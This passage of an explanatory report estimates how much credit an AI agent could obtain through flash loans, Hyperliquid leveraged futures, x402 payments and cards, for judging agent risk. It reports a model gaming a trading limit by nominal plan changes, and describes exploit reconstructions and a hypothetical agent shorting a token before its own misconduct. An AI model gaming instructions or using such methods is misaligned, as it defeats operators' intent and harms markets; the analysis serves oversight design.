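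The network fee depends on the blockchain and how busy it is, but not on the size of the loan, because the fee is for computation. Mandin found a typical fee of two or three cents across 11 blockchains, most of them much cheaper than Ethereum.

Lenders can charge so little because a flash loan costs them nothing extra. They already hold the deposits for their main business, and the loan is too short to keep the money from other uses. Of the 93 providers that Mandin studied, 18 never collected a fee. The 93 together earned just over $90 million, or about 0.003% of the amount lent. Excluding loans that attackers are known to have used, they earned about $60 million, so roughly a third of the income came from known attacks.

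The money available for flash loans has grown and shrunk with DeFi. Aave offered more than $1 billion for them in September 2020, and by early 2025 its pools held over $20 billion. No single loan could use all of that, because the money was spread over eight blockchains and a flash loan can draw on only one. Within a blockchain, the amount a borrower can take also depends on the lender's design. Morpho's *Flash Loans* explains that a borrower can draw on all of Morpho's markets at once, even though its ordinary loans come from separate markets.

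The sums available can also fall quickly. BanklessTimes' *Binance Research Flags Record April DeFi Hacks, Triggering $13B Liquidity Exodus* (2026) reports that about $13 billion left major protocols after the exploits of April 2026. Anyone estimating how much an agent could flash-borrow needs the pool balances at the time, because a figure from even a few months earlier may be badly wrong.

### What borrowers do with the money

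Mandin collected records of nearly 24 million flash loans, worth over $3 trillion, made between 2020 and January 2025 on Ethereum and 10 other blockchains that use its software. About 10 million of these loans, worth more than $2 trillion, were made in 2024. The dollar totals overstate how much money was ever available, because they count the same deposit each time somebody borrows it. For example, a $1 million pool that lends out its full balance a thousand times in a day adds $1 billion to the total.

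Loans on Ethereum averaged over $3 million, while those on Optimism, the next highest, averaged a little over $40,000. There were only about 4,000 flash mints in the whole period.

More than 75% of the loans were for arbitrage, which means buying an asset in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. Decentralised exchanges offer many such chances because a large trade in one pool changes the price there but not in other pools. In July 2020, for example, a trader borrowed about $2.05 million of the stablecoin USDC, exchanged it for DAI in one pool and back in another, and made about $16,200. Most arbitrage is far smaller, and the median loan was around $100 or less.

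A trader with plenty of money may still prefer a flash loan, because holding cash in readiness has a cost. Mandin sets this out as a simple model. Let R be the interest a trader gives up by keeping a dollar idle for some period, ρ the chance that an opportunity comes up in that period, and f the full cost of flash-borrowing a dollar. Each dollar of the trader's own money that gets used has cost R ÷ ρ on average, so the flash loan is cheaper when

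ρ < R ÷ f

If holding idle money costs 0.01% a day and a flash loan costs 0.05%, the flash loan is cheaper unless opportunities come up on more than one day in five. If the lender charges no fee, the flash loan is nearly always cheaper. The model wrongly treats the network fee as proportional to the loan, so it understates the cost of small loans and overstates the cost of large ones.

Flash loans also let people without capital liquidate other borrowers' loans. The liquidator in Morpho's example, who repaid $86,010 of debt, could have flash-borrowed that sum, sold enough of the collateral to pay it back and kept the rest. This helps the lending pools, which depend on liquidators to repay bad loans quickly.

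Refinancing is another common use. A borrower who has pledged ether for a stablecoin loan may want to pledge a bitcoin token instead, but have already spent the stablecoins needed to repay the loan. A flash loan pays off the old debt and releases the ether. The borrower then exchanges the ether for the bitcoin token, takes out a new loan against it and uses that loan to repay the flash loan. Borrowers can use the same method to switch the currency of a debt, or to sell some of the collateral and pay off part of the debt.

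A borrower can also build a leveraged position in one step instead of looping. With 100 of its own capital and an LTV of 80%, an agent can flash-borrow 400, buy more of the collateral asset, deposit all 500, borrow 400 against it and repay the flash loan. The position is then five times the agent's capital, a limit that repeated borrowing only approaches, though any fees or trading costs reduce the position slightly. Another Aave guide, also titled *Flash Loans*, describes a shortcut in which the flash loan becomes an ordinary loan if the borrower opens the position within the transaction.

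Some uses of flash loans are harmful. Wash traders, who buy from and sell to themselves to make a token look popular, can use the loans to trade in larger amounts. Attackers use flash loans to exploit faults in other smart contracts, and their loans average in the millions of dollars.

Mandin left more than 13% of the loans unclassified. Their average size was close to that of the loans used in attacks, so Mandin suspects that many were unreported attacks. That is possible, since Mandin labels a loan as an attack only if it matches a published account. But size is weak evidence, because Mandin identifies refinancing mainly from records that certain Aave contracts produce, and large refinancings elsewhere could also be unclassified.

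### Who can take one

In March 2020 the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2020) wrote that with flash loans "anybody can be a whale", meaning a trader with enormous holdings. Mandin's account five years later suggests that flash loans were less accessible than that. Borrowers needed a custom smart contract and a way to spot opportunities in real time, and the people who managed both were highly skilled. Arbitrage on Ethereum and Polygon was also very competitive, and no small group of users dominated it from 2022 onwards. The records cannot show how many users there were, or how many were AI agents, because one person can have many addresses.

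Software has since removed part of the technical barrier. Enso, for example, turns a user's list of steps into a single transaction that includes the flash loan. An agent that can code could also write its own contract. Neither helps much with finding a profitable trade before others do. Even an agent that finds one first can lose the profit, because whoever assembles the next block of transactions may see its pending trade, copy it and run the copy instead.

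### The bZx incidents of February 2020

Within a month of Aave's first flash loan, borrowers had twice used flash loans to take money from bZx, a lending and margin-trading platform on Ethereum. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs both incidents from the ledger.

On 15 February a trader flash-borrowed 10,000 ether, then worth about $2.6 million, for a negligible fee. The trader used some of it as margin at bZx to open a position so large that bZx's order drove up the price on the exchange that filled it. bZx's lenders paid about three times the market price for a bitcoin token, and the trader sold the same token at an inflated price. A check in bZx's contracts should have blocked the position, but it did not run properly.

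The trader made 1,194 ether, or about $350,000 by the paper's estimate, and bZx's lenders lost about 2,331 ether. Anyone who traded the exchange's price back to normal could collect most of the difference.

Three days later, a borrower took another flash loan, of 7,500 ether (about $2.1 million), from bZx itself. The borrower's purchases pushed up the price of a stablecoin called sUSD in the two markets that bZx used to value collateral. bZx then accepted sUSD as collateral at nearly two and a half times its real value, so the borrower could take out more ether than the sUSD was worth and had no reason to pay that ether back. The borrower made 2,381 ether, or about $635,000, and bZx's lenders lost an estimated 2,700 ether. The network fees were about $132 in the first incident and $119 in the second.

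Neither borrower made as much as it could have. Qin and colleagues modelled the markets as they stood just before each incident and used a program to search for the most profitable amounts to trade, which took less than 13 milliseconds. With those amounts, the first trade would have made $829,500, or 2.37 times the actual profit, and the second $1.1 million, or 1.73 times. When they tested the trades on a copy of the blockchain, the second made as much as 6,262 ether, but that version needed more computation than a block could hold in February 2020. A version small enough to fit made 4,167 ether.

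The optimal trades needed less credit than the actual loans provided. In the first incident, the trader used 6,800 of the 10,000 ether borrowed, while the optimal trade used only about 3,900. In the second, the optimal trade used less than 5,000 of the 7,500 borrowed. Flash loans provided so much credit that it no longer limited the gain, which depended on the size of the markets and on how much bZx had to lose.

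An agent's own capital (W) is therefore a very poor predictor of the largest gain (G) from a fault it can exploit in one transaction. This is why it can be reasonable for a theorist to assume an attacker with unlimited wealth, or for a tester to give an AI model a generous starting balance.

### How much attackers have taken

Tim Hall of the University of Winchester and Remo Stieger, formerly of SyntiFi Risk Intelligence, published a broader count in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Hall and Stieger found 72 flash-loan attacks across seven blockchains between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion. DeFi as a whole suffered 254 successful attacks and lost $6.568 billion in that time, so flash loans played a part in 28% of the attacks and 18.44% of the losses.

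On these figures, the average flash-loan attack took about $17 million, and the average attack without one took about $29 million. Flash-loan attacks were probably smaller on average because many of the biggest DeFi thefts, such as those made with a stolen private key, don't require capital.

Losses from individual flash-loan attacks ranged from $80,000 to $197 million, and attacks of $10 million or more accounted for over 88% of the total. One attack on a project's voting system caused $181 million in losses. More than 80% of the losses were on Ethereum.

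Hall and Stieger divide the attacks into those that manipulate a price feed, as in the second bZx incident, and those that exploit a fault in a contract's logic. Logic faults caused 28% of the losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that. A project can protect itself from price manipulation by getting its prices from a source that one trade cannot move. Logic faults have no general remedy, because each is a mistake in a particular program. Mandin is more optimistic and finds that a new design typically suffers one or more attacks, after which money moves to safer contracts.

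The $1.211 billion total measures losses in attacks that used a flash loan, including some that a wealthy attacker could have carried out with its own money. Qin and colleagues describe flash loans as merely accelerating such attacks. The total is also much lower than some descriptions suggest. *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei, 2023) puts flash loans "often at the centre" of at least $6.5 billion in DeFi thefts. Hall and Stieger's count covers a similar total but links less than a fifth of it to flash loans.

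Hall and Stieger call the threat significant "but not existential", noting that the use of flash loans kept growing and that losses exceeded 0.5% of the amount borrowed in only one six-month period. Their conclusion seems right for DeFi as a whole, but the percentage is a poor measure of the danger. The amount borrowed counts the same deposits repeatedly, so almost any loss looks small beside it. That loss can still force a single project to close. Bunni, a decentralised exchange, shut down in October 2025 after a flash-loan attack took $8.4 million, saying it could not afford a secure relaunch.

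That attack came after July 2024, when the study's data end, and others have followed. EconoTimes' *Avalanche Tranche Vault Loses About $1.01 Million in USD Coin (USDC)* (2026) describes one from October 2026. It also cites a report by the security firm Blockaid, which looked at 60 major exploits and found none in which a stablecoin's issuer froze or recovered the money. Issuers' power to freeze funds is one of the few controls left once an agent holds its own keys, but it has therefore done little for the victims of recent exploits.

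### What a flash loan cannot pay for

An agent must repay a flash loan within the same transaction, so it can't hold the money overnight, wait for a price to rise or keep the money until a court has ruled. It can't send the money to a bank, pay a person or rent computers with it, because the money wouldn't come back in time. It can't move the money to another blockchain either.

Even the first bZx incident depended on more than a flash loan. The trader had only 71 of the eventual 1,194 ether when the first transaction ended. The rest was tied up in an ordinary loan, for which the trader had put up 5,500 ether of the borrowed money as collateral. Recovering it took two days and 74 more transactions, and a price change in that time could have led to liquidation. A flash loan can help set up a longer position, but that position needs its own collateral and carries its own risk.

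The borrower, however, keeps any profit. The second borrower at bZx paid $119 in fees and made $635,000 in one transaction. An agent that starts with almost nothing could use such a gain as collateral for ordinary loans or as margin for leveraged trades, so an estimate of W can be out of date within seconds.

How much a flash loan adds to G therefore depends on how quickly an opportunity pays out. In the earlier example, a market fault pays 2% on up to $1 million. An agent with $10,000 of its own could flash-borrow the other $990,000 for $495 and make about $19,500 instead of $200, but only if it can exploit the fault within one transaction. A flash loan would not help if the fault took an hour to pay out.

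A project can use the same limit as a defence. If tokens must be held in an account for a day before they can be used to vote, nobody can win the vote with flash-borrowed tokens. An agent also can't post a bond with a flash loan, because the bond has to stay in place after the transaction ends.

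## Hyperliquid: leveraged positions in perpetual futures

Unlike a flash loan, which ends with its transaction, a position in perpetual futures can stay open for months. On Hyperliquid, the largest decentralised exchange for these contracts, a trader who deposits $10,000 can hold a bitcoin position worth up to $400,000. Trading there averaged $6.6 billion a day in July 2026, which *Public Trader Identity* (2026) puts at 36.8% of all perpetual futures trading on decentralised venues.

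### How the contract works

An ordinary futures contract fixes a price today for a trade on a later date, while a perpetual future has no such date. The trader on the long side gains when the asset's price rises, and the trader on the short side gains when it falls. Neither has to own or deliver the asset. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) compares perpetuals to contracts for difference, in which one party pays the other the change in price.

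To open a position, a trader deposits margin equal to the position's value divided by the chosen leverage, so a $200,000 position at 20x leverage needs $10,000.

Because the contract never expires, its price could drift away from the price of the asset. Funding payments pull it back. When the contract trades above the asset, longs pay shorts, which makes it less attractive to be long, and when it trades below, shorts pay longs. On Hyperliquid these payments are made every hour and depend on the size of the position, not the deposit. At an hourly rate of 0.00125%, a trader who deposits $10,000 and is long $200,000 pays $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, which is 0.6% of the deposit.

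### A $10,000 deposit at twentyfold leverage

An agent that deposits $10,000 can take a $200,000 long position in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, because Hyperliquid allows leverage of up to 20 times on SOL. If SOL rises by 5%, the agent gains $10,000, doubling its stake. A 5% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange has to close the position before the price drops that far.

Forced closing starts when the agent's equity, meaning its deposit plus or minus any gain or loss, drops below the maintenance margin. Hyperliquid sets the maintenance margin at half the initial margin that the asset's highest leverage would require. For SOL that is 2.5% of the position's value, or $5,000 at the start. The formula on Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* page gives the fall that triggers closing:

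fall = (margin − maintenance margin) ÷ position value ÷ (1 − maintenance rate)

fall = (10,000 − 5,000) ÷ 200,000 ÷ 0.975 = 2.56%

The last division accounts for the maintenance requirement shrinking as the position loses value. The maintenance rate depends on the asset, not on the leverage the trader picks. Bitcoin's maximum leverage is 40x, so its maintenance rate is 1.25%, and a $200,000 bitcoin position backed by the same $10,000 would survive a price fall of up to 3.8%.

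Hyperliquid decides when to forcibly close a leveraged position using a mark price, which combines prices on other exchanges with prices from its own order book. This means a single odd trade cannot easily trigger a liquidation.

| Fall in SOL | Left of the $10,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | About $4,870 | The exchange starts selling the position on the open market |
| 3.4% | About $3,220 | If the market has not absorbed the sale, a backstop vault takes the position and the remaining margin |
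| 5% | Nothing | Any further fall is somebody else's loss |

When the exchange liquidates a position above $100,000, its first order sells only a fifth of it. If that is not enough, any further order in the next 30 seconds covers everything that remains. The trader keeps any margin left after a successful sale.

OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* explains that a forced sale is an ordinary order, so it needs a buyer. When buyers are scarce, the backstop vault takes over the failing position along with its margin. The vault is part of HLP, a larger pool that Hyperliquid's users fund in the hope of a return. The vault makes money on average, but its depositors lose money if the price keeps moving against a position and uses up the margin.

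The last resort is auto-deleveraging, in which the exchange closes winning positions because the losers cannot pay. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* gives the ranking for traders in profit:

(mark price ÷ entry price) × (position value ÷ account value)

The exchange closes the positions with the highest scores first, at the previous mark price. Their holders keep the gains they had made up to then but miss any later ones. An agent whose SOL position had risen by 5% would score 1.05 × (210,000 ÷ 20,000), or about 11, while an unleveraged holder with the same entry price would score 1.05. Profitable positions with high leverage are therefore among the first to be closed. Most large exchanges use a similar method, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) cites an estimate that these exchanges handle 95% of perpetual trading.

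The crash of October 2025 triggered all of these stages. How Crypto Works' *The HLP Design* reports more than $20 billion of forced closings across the crypto market, about half of them on Hyperliquid. For the first time in over two years, Hyperliquid closed winning positions in cross-margin accounts, where one deposit backs several positions. HLP earned over $40 million in a day, roughly 10% of its capital, because prices rebounded after it had taken over the failing positions, but its depositors would have borne the losses if prices had kept falling.

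### Who may trade, and how much

Hyperliquid requires no identity check, but its terms of use exclude some people by location or nationality. Datawallet's *Hyperliquid Supported and Restricted Countries* lists the United States, the Canadian province of Ontario, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba as restricted. According to Datawallet's *Is Hyperliquid Available in the USA?*, the website enforces the American ban based on where a visitor appears to be. The terms apply to people and companies, so an operator in a barred country isn't entitled to trade through an agent either.

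Leverage depends on the asset and the size of the position. These are the main limits in Hyperliquid's *Margin tiers*:

| Asset | Highest leverage | Position size it covers | Highest leverage above that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 40 | Up to $150 million | 20 |
| Ether | 25 | Up to $100 million | 15 |
| SOL | 20 | Up to $70 million | 10 |
| XRP | 20 | Up to $40 million | 10 |
| 22 tokens, including AAVE and DOGE | 10 | Up to $20 million | 5 |
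| 13 smaller tokens | 10 | Up to $3 million | 5 |

Some other assets allow only threefold leverage. The tiers require proportionally more margin for large positions but do not forbid them. A trader with $3.75 million could hold $150 million of bitcoin, and neither a credit history nor a guarantor would change that amount.

Regulated venues are far stricter. BigGo Finance's *Perpetual Futures Head to US Shores* (2026) reports that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) approved bitcoin perpetuals in May 2026 and stock perpetuals in November. Coinbase, which already sells wallets for agents, has clearance for the stock contracts. The brokerage Robinhood plans to offer bitcoin and ether perpetuals with up to tenfold leverage. Under Robinhood's *Perpetual futures margin tiers by contract*, the contracts with the highest limits allow tenfold leverage on up to $1 million, threefold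 at $10 million and twofold at $20 million. Above $20 million, customers must put up the position's full value. One smaller contract allows tenfold leverage only up to $50,000.

The difference is largest for big positions. A $10 million bitcoin position requires $250,000 in margin on Hyperliquid, while Robinhood's tiers would require about $3.3 million. A licensed American broker must also verify its customers, so an agent that trades through one uses the account of somebody the broker can find.

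Hyperliquid may come under the same rules. *CFTC chair outlines two paths for Hyperliquid’s US entry* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has named two licensing routes into the American market for Hyperliquid and has ruled out a special exemption. The exchange operator CME Group and a group backed by Citadel Securities are suing the CFTC over the American contracts, arguing that perpetuals are swaps and should be regulated by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

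### Keys that can trade but not withdraw

An operator can let software trade on Hyperliquid without giving it the account's main key. Hyperliquid's *Nonces and API wallets* describes a separate key, called an API wallet or agent wallet, which the main account approves to sign orders for that account and its sub-accounts. The term "agent wallet" predates the current interest in AI agents and covers any trading program. The key can expire, and the owner can replace it.

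The API key holds no money. It also cannot withdraw funds, according to Aegis' *HyperLiquid API Key*, a guide for users of a trading service. Transfers out of the account need a signature from the main key.

An operator can therefore let an agent take leveraged positions without letting it withdraw the deposit. The agent can still lose the whole deposit, and whoever takes the other side of its trades gains what it loses. The surest way to limit the damage is to keep little money in the agent's account. If a sub-account holds $10,000, the agent can lose only that $10,000, however much the operator has elsewhere.

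None of this restricts an agent that holds the main key or has a second account its operator doesn't know about.

### The ether position and the JELLY token

Two episodes in March 2025 showed how a position too large for its market could move losses from a trader to the vault's depositors.

On 12 March a trader held a long position of more than $300 million in ether, then withdrew much of the margin, including profits, which left the position close to liquidation. The order book could not absorb the whole position at once, so the vault took it over and sold it at falling prices. The vault's depositors lost about $4 million, and the trader kept a profit of about $1.8 million.

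Selling $300 million of ether quickly pushes the price down, so the seller receives less than the quoted price. In this case, the depositors bore that loss. The software worked as designed, but the rules let a trader withdraw profits at the quoted price before anyone knew what the position would sell for.

Hyperliquid responded by lowering its maximum leverage from 50 to 40 for bitcoin and from 50 to 25 for ether. It also began to require more margin from traders who withdraw money while a position is open. The current rule, in Hyperliquid's *Margining*, requires them to leave at least 10% of the total value of their open positions as margin. In the earlier SOL example, the agent has $20,000 of equity and a $210,000 position after a 5% rise. It would have to leave $21,000, so it could withdraw nothing. SOL would have to rise by about 5.6% before the agent could withdraw any profit without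 reducing the position.

Two weeks later, on 26 March, the vault inherited a short position of a few million dollars in JELLY, a little-traded token with a much smaller market, while the token's price was rising several-fold. Unlike a long position, a short position has no maximum loss, because the price can keep rising. The vault's paper loss passed $10 million. The research firm Four Pillars points to a flaw in how the vault closed inherited positions. It traded equal amounts on a fixed timetable, regardless of how few orders were available to trade against. As those orders disappeared, each of the vault's trades pushed the price higher and increased its loss.

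Hyperliquid's validators, who run the computers that maintain its blockchain, voted to remove the contract. They settled every position at $0.0095, close to the price at which the short had begun and far below the market price of about $0.05. The vault finished with a small profit. Traders who had bet on the rise lost their paper gains, though the foundation behind Hyperliquid promised to compensate them, except those whose addresses it had flagged as suspicious.

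Afterwards, Hyperliquid tied its caps on total open positions in a token more closely to the token's market value. It also limited how much of HLP's money the backstop vault could use. Once the vault's losses pass a threshold, the exchange now uses auto-deleveraging instead of drawing on the rest of HLP's money. Validators vote on removing thinly traded contracts.

These changes make a repeat less profitable, but the vote may matter more for estimating what an agent could gain. Validators have shown that they will replace a market price they consider illegitimate, so a large profit on Hyperliquid isn't certain until the trader has closed the position and withdrawn the money. This power helps protect against manipulation, but it also puts honest traders' profits at risk, and they have no contract to cite if a vote goes against them.

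### Alpha Arena: language models with real money

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid without human intervention. Four came from American companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two from Chinese companies (Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1). The models could trade perpetuals on six cryptocurrencies. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, technical indicators and its account status, but no news. It then chose to buy, sell, hold or close, and set the size and leverage of each position itself.

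Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* follows one trade in detail. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude bought about $67,000 of bitcoin at twentyfold leverage. It already held about $12,400 of XRP at eightfold leverage. Only part of the account backed each position, so Claude's total exposure was nearly eight times its capital rather than twenty. Claude held the bitcoin through 443 decisions over nearly 16 hours, until the price reached Claude's target of $111,000 and the position closed automatically. The price had risen by 2.8%, and the trade made roughly $1,800 before fees, or 18% of the account.

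Few of the models' trades went so well. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances at the close on 3 November:

| Model | Final balance | Change from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

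Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300 in just over two weeks, a loss of 30%. Human customers also tend to lose money. BigGo Finance cites researchers at Stanford and Columbia who found that retail users lost about $1.1 billion on Hyperliquid between March 2025 and June 2026.

The ranking is very weak evidence of which model trades best. Each model had one account for a short period in one market, and the six assets it could trade tend to rise and fall together. Leverage widened the spread of results, so a few lucky or unlucky trades could decide a model's place. In Nof1's tests, Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. In a small field, the trader with the largest positions will quite often finish first or last by chance. Nof1 warned of limited statistical power and found that the rankings changed from run to run.

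The amount of leverage also reflected Nof1's choices. In early tests, the models traded too often and lost their small gains to fees, so Nof1 introduced leverage and encouraged fewer, larger positions. The contest shows that language models could operate leveraged accounts unattended in 2025, but not how much they would have borrowed on their own.

In one version of the test, Nof1 barred the model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's private reasoning included complaints about the limit, and the model submitted a nominal change to its trading plan before going back to holding. It followed the wording of the instruction but defeated its purpose. A trading key that cannot sign withdrawals prevents them whether or not the model cooperates.

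Nof1 began another round, Season 1.5, on 20 November 2025, with models trading American stocks. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student paper, lists eight models with $10,000 each. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models*, relying on a post on X, reports that Grok 4.20 finished with about $11,060 and was the only model to make a profit. Qwen did not keep its lead from the earlier round, but the market and rules had changed, so even that comparison is weak. All these models are now at least a year old.

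Tests on past data allow far more trials, but their results can also be misleading. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* describes agents that ranked futures contracts by expected performance. When the testers picked validation days at random, the agents' validation scores exceeded their scores on a private test by more than 0.2 in 26 of 28 runs. Testing in date order produced smaller gaps.

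### What a position adds to the largest gain

An agent can't spend a leveraged position, but it can use one to profit from an event that it causes or knows about in advance. Suppose an agent maintains software for a crypto project and its misconduct would cut the price of the project's token by 20%. A short position placed beforehand with $10,000 would earn $2,000 without leverage and $20,000 at tenfold leverage, before fees and funding. Leverage therefore increases G from the bet tenfold for the same misconduct, and none of the money has to come from the project itself.

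The agent has to be right about timing as well as direction. At tenfold leverage on a token with a 5% maintenance rate, a price rise of less than 5% before the bad news arrived would force the short to close. At threefold leverage, the short could stay open through a rise of about 27%, but the same 20% fall would earn only $6,000. An agent that controls when the event happens can safely use more leverage than one that only expects it.

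*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines a related kind of bet, a contract that pays according to a price at a set moment. Some traders pushed that price in their own favour and made $8.2 million in total, or $5,096 per manipulated round, nearly all of it from retail traders. The paper counts traders as manipulators only if they took part in at least five such rounds and made at least $2,000 from them, so the average leaves out many who tried and failed. Even so, it suggests that modest gains can add up through repetition. A bond sized for a single round would be too small for an agent that could manipulate hundreds of rounds before anyone noticed.

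Market depth limits how large the bet can be. Every dollar of a short position needs a buyer, and a large order in a thin market worsens its own price, both when the position is opened and when it is closed. Hyperliquid as a whole is deep. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) covers $1.93 trillion of trading in 199 of its markets over about eight months, or about $8 billion a day. But that total is a poor guide to the market for a token an agent could affect. Bitcoin can absorb a very large bet, but hardly any single agent could move its price. An agent could more easily move the price of a small project's token, where a large bet is much harder to place.

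An agent's winnings come from the traders on the losing side. If the price moves so fast that those traders run out of margin, the exchange may close the agent's position early. Highly leveraged winning positions are among the first it closes. Positions on Hyperliquid are public, so other traders can see a large bet as it builds. Investigators can later see which address placed the bet, but they need other evidence to connect that address to an agent or its operator.

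## x402, cards and agent accounts: when a payment system lets an agent owe money

Most payment systems move money but do not lend it. An agent with $50 in a wallet cannot make a $51 payment. The agent can owe money only if a seller delivers before being paid, or if the agent pays with a credential that draws on somebody's credit limit, such as a credit card. x402, a new payment standard for software, nearly always requires payment up front. Cards often do not, and the cardholder owes what the agent spends.

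### One purchase with x402

Web servers have long had a status code, 402, for "Payment Required", but no standard way to state a price or accept payment. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues report in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* that sites using the internet company Cloudflare send over a billion 402 replies a day. Coinbase wrote x402 so that a program could read the reply and pay. The buyer needs no account, subscription or access key, and the protocol includes no identity check.

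*x402 Specification v2* gives the example of a program requesting market data from a server. The server replies with a price of one cent in the stablecoin USDC, the blockchain to use, the address to pay and a time limit of 60 seconds. The program signs an authorisation for that exact transfer and resends the request with the authorisation attached. The authorisation works only once and, in the example, expires after 65 seconds.

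The seller can pass the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, the amount and the time window, confirms that the buyer's wallet holds enough, and simulates the transfer before submitting it. According to Cloudflare, the facilitator never holds the funds, so the USDC goes straight from buyer to seller. The server delivers the data with a confirmation of payment.

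In this sequence the buyer pays first and risks receiving worthless data or none at all. A stablecoin transfer can't be disputed the way a card payment can. Some sellers may deliver after the facilitator's check but before the transfer, which is a small risk because the check doesn't reserve the money. If the wallet is empty when the transfer runs, the seller has given away one cent's worth of data.

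An agent can't borrow by paying through x402, although outside lenders have begun to finance x402 purchases. The specification leaves budgets to whoever builds the buyer's software, so x402 itself doesn't stop an agent from spending its whole wallet through many small payments.

### Vouchers, batches and deferred payment

x402's *Payment Schemes* lists three arrangements. Under "exact", the buyer pays a fixed price. Under "upto", the buyer signs for a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, which suits services such as text generation, where nobody knows the cost until the work is finished. Only "batch-settlement" lets the seller serve many requests and collect the money later. This avoids sending a blockchain transaction for every one-cent purchase, which can cost more than the purchase itself.

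In x402 batch settlement, the buyer must first lock money in escrow, a smart contract that holds it for the two sides. Each signed voucher is a claim on that deposit, so the buyer is not borrowing. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes each voucher as a cumulative "I owe you".

x402's *Batch Settlement* describes a weather service that charges up to one cent per request. By default, the buyer's software deposits five times the maximum price, or five cents. If each request costs the full cent, the buyer signs a voucher for one cent with the first request, a voucher for two cents with the second, and so on. Each voucher replaces the last, so the seller needs to keep only the newest. The buyer must top up the deposit before its total passes five cents.

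The seller still carries some risk, because it delivers before it collects. A buyer can ask for the unspent deposit back, and the seller must claim what it is owed before that withdrawal takes effect. In the documentation's example, the withdrawal takes a day and the seller's software claims every minute, so the seller has about 1,440 chances to collect. It would lose money only if its software failed for a whole day or lost the vouchers, which is why the documentation recommends durable storage. x402 accurately calls this version "capital-backed", since the agent cannot owe more than it has locked up and cannot use the locked money for anything else.

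Other companies batch payments too. Circle, which issues USDC, collects x402 authorisations and settles only the net positions. If one agent owes another $10 and is owed $8, only $2 has to move. In its developer documentation, Circle also promises sellers that its route "guarantees settlement", which would shift the risk of non-payment from the seller to Circle. The crypto exchange OKX has a scheme it calls "deferred". The buyer signs each call with a temporary key, and a facilitator combines many authorisations into one transaction, according to OKX's *API reference*. A deferred scheme gives an agent credit only if no one has locked the buyer's money before the seller delivers.

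Cloudflare has proposed a version of x402 in which the server delivers before it is paid. Under this deferred scheme, the buyer signs a promise to pay, the server matches the signature to an account and delivers, and payment follows later by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. Allen and colleagues want the delay partly to leave time for disputes and partly to give heavy users one bill instead of thousands. The x402 specification mentions "deferred" as a possible scheme, but x402's current list of schemes doesn't include it.

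Cloudflare already bills this way outside x402. In the private test of its pay per crawl service, a crawler (a program that reads web pages in bulk) collects pages throughout the day, and Cloudflare then charges a connected card or bank account at the end of it. This is post-paid credit, so a crawler that read 100,000 pages at one cent each would owe $1,000 by the evening. Unlike the buyer in a simple x402 purchase, the crawler must have an account and a payment method that belong to someone.

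### A card in an agent's hands

When someone pays by card, the merchant first asks the card's issuer, usually a bank, to authorise the amount. The issuer checks the available credit and looks for signs of fraud, then approves or declines within seconds. Approval reduces the available credit but moves no money. The merchant submits the final charge later, and the issuer normally pays the merchant's bank within a few days. With a credit card, the cardholder receives a monthly statement and then has about three weeks to pay. A purchase made early in the billing cycle can therefore go unpaid for about seven weeks without interest.

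During those weeks the issuer is lending to the cardholder, who owes the same debt whether a person or a program entered the card details. A debit or prepaid card works in much the same way at the till but draws on money the holder already has, apart from any overdraft.

Card companies have tried to avoid giving agents the card number. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, replace the number with a token, a substitute credential that the cardholder can restrict and cancel without cancelling the card. Stripe, which processes payments for online merchants, has a similar token that works with one seller, up to a set amount and until a set date. An agent given a token for $80 at one shop has $80 of credit, even if the card's limit is $10,000.

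These limits apply mainly at authorisation, and the final charge can be higher than the amount authorised. Hotels, restaurants and fuel stations routinely charge a different amount from the one they first requested. A limit on each purchase is also weak without a limit on the total, because an agent that may spend $80 at a time can spend $8,000 in a hundred purchases.

Disputes are harder. A cardholder can contest a charge, and the issuer may then reverse the payment and recover the money from the merchant's bank. American law caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. But the cap doesn't cover purchases the cardholder gave someone else authority to make, and a person who gives an agent a card to buy running shoes has given it some authority. If the agent buys three pairs, the issuer can't easily tell whether the agent made a mistake or the customer changed their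 mind. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes how a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A token limited to one seller and one amount helps here too, because it records at least part of the instruction.

### Dots and Muse

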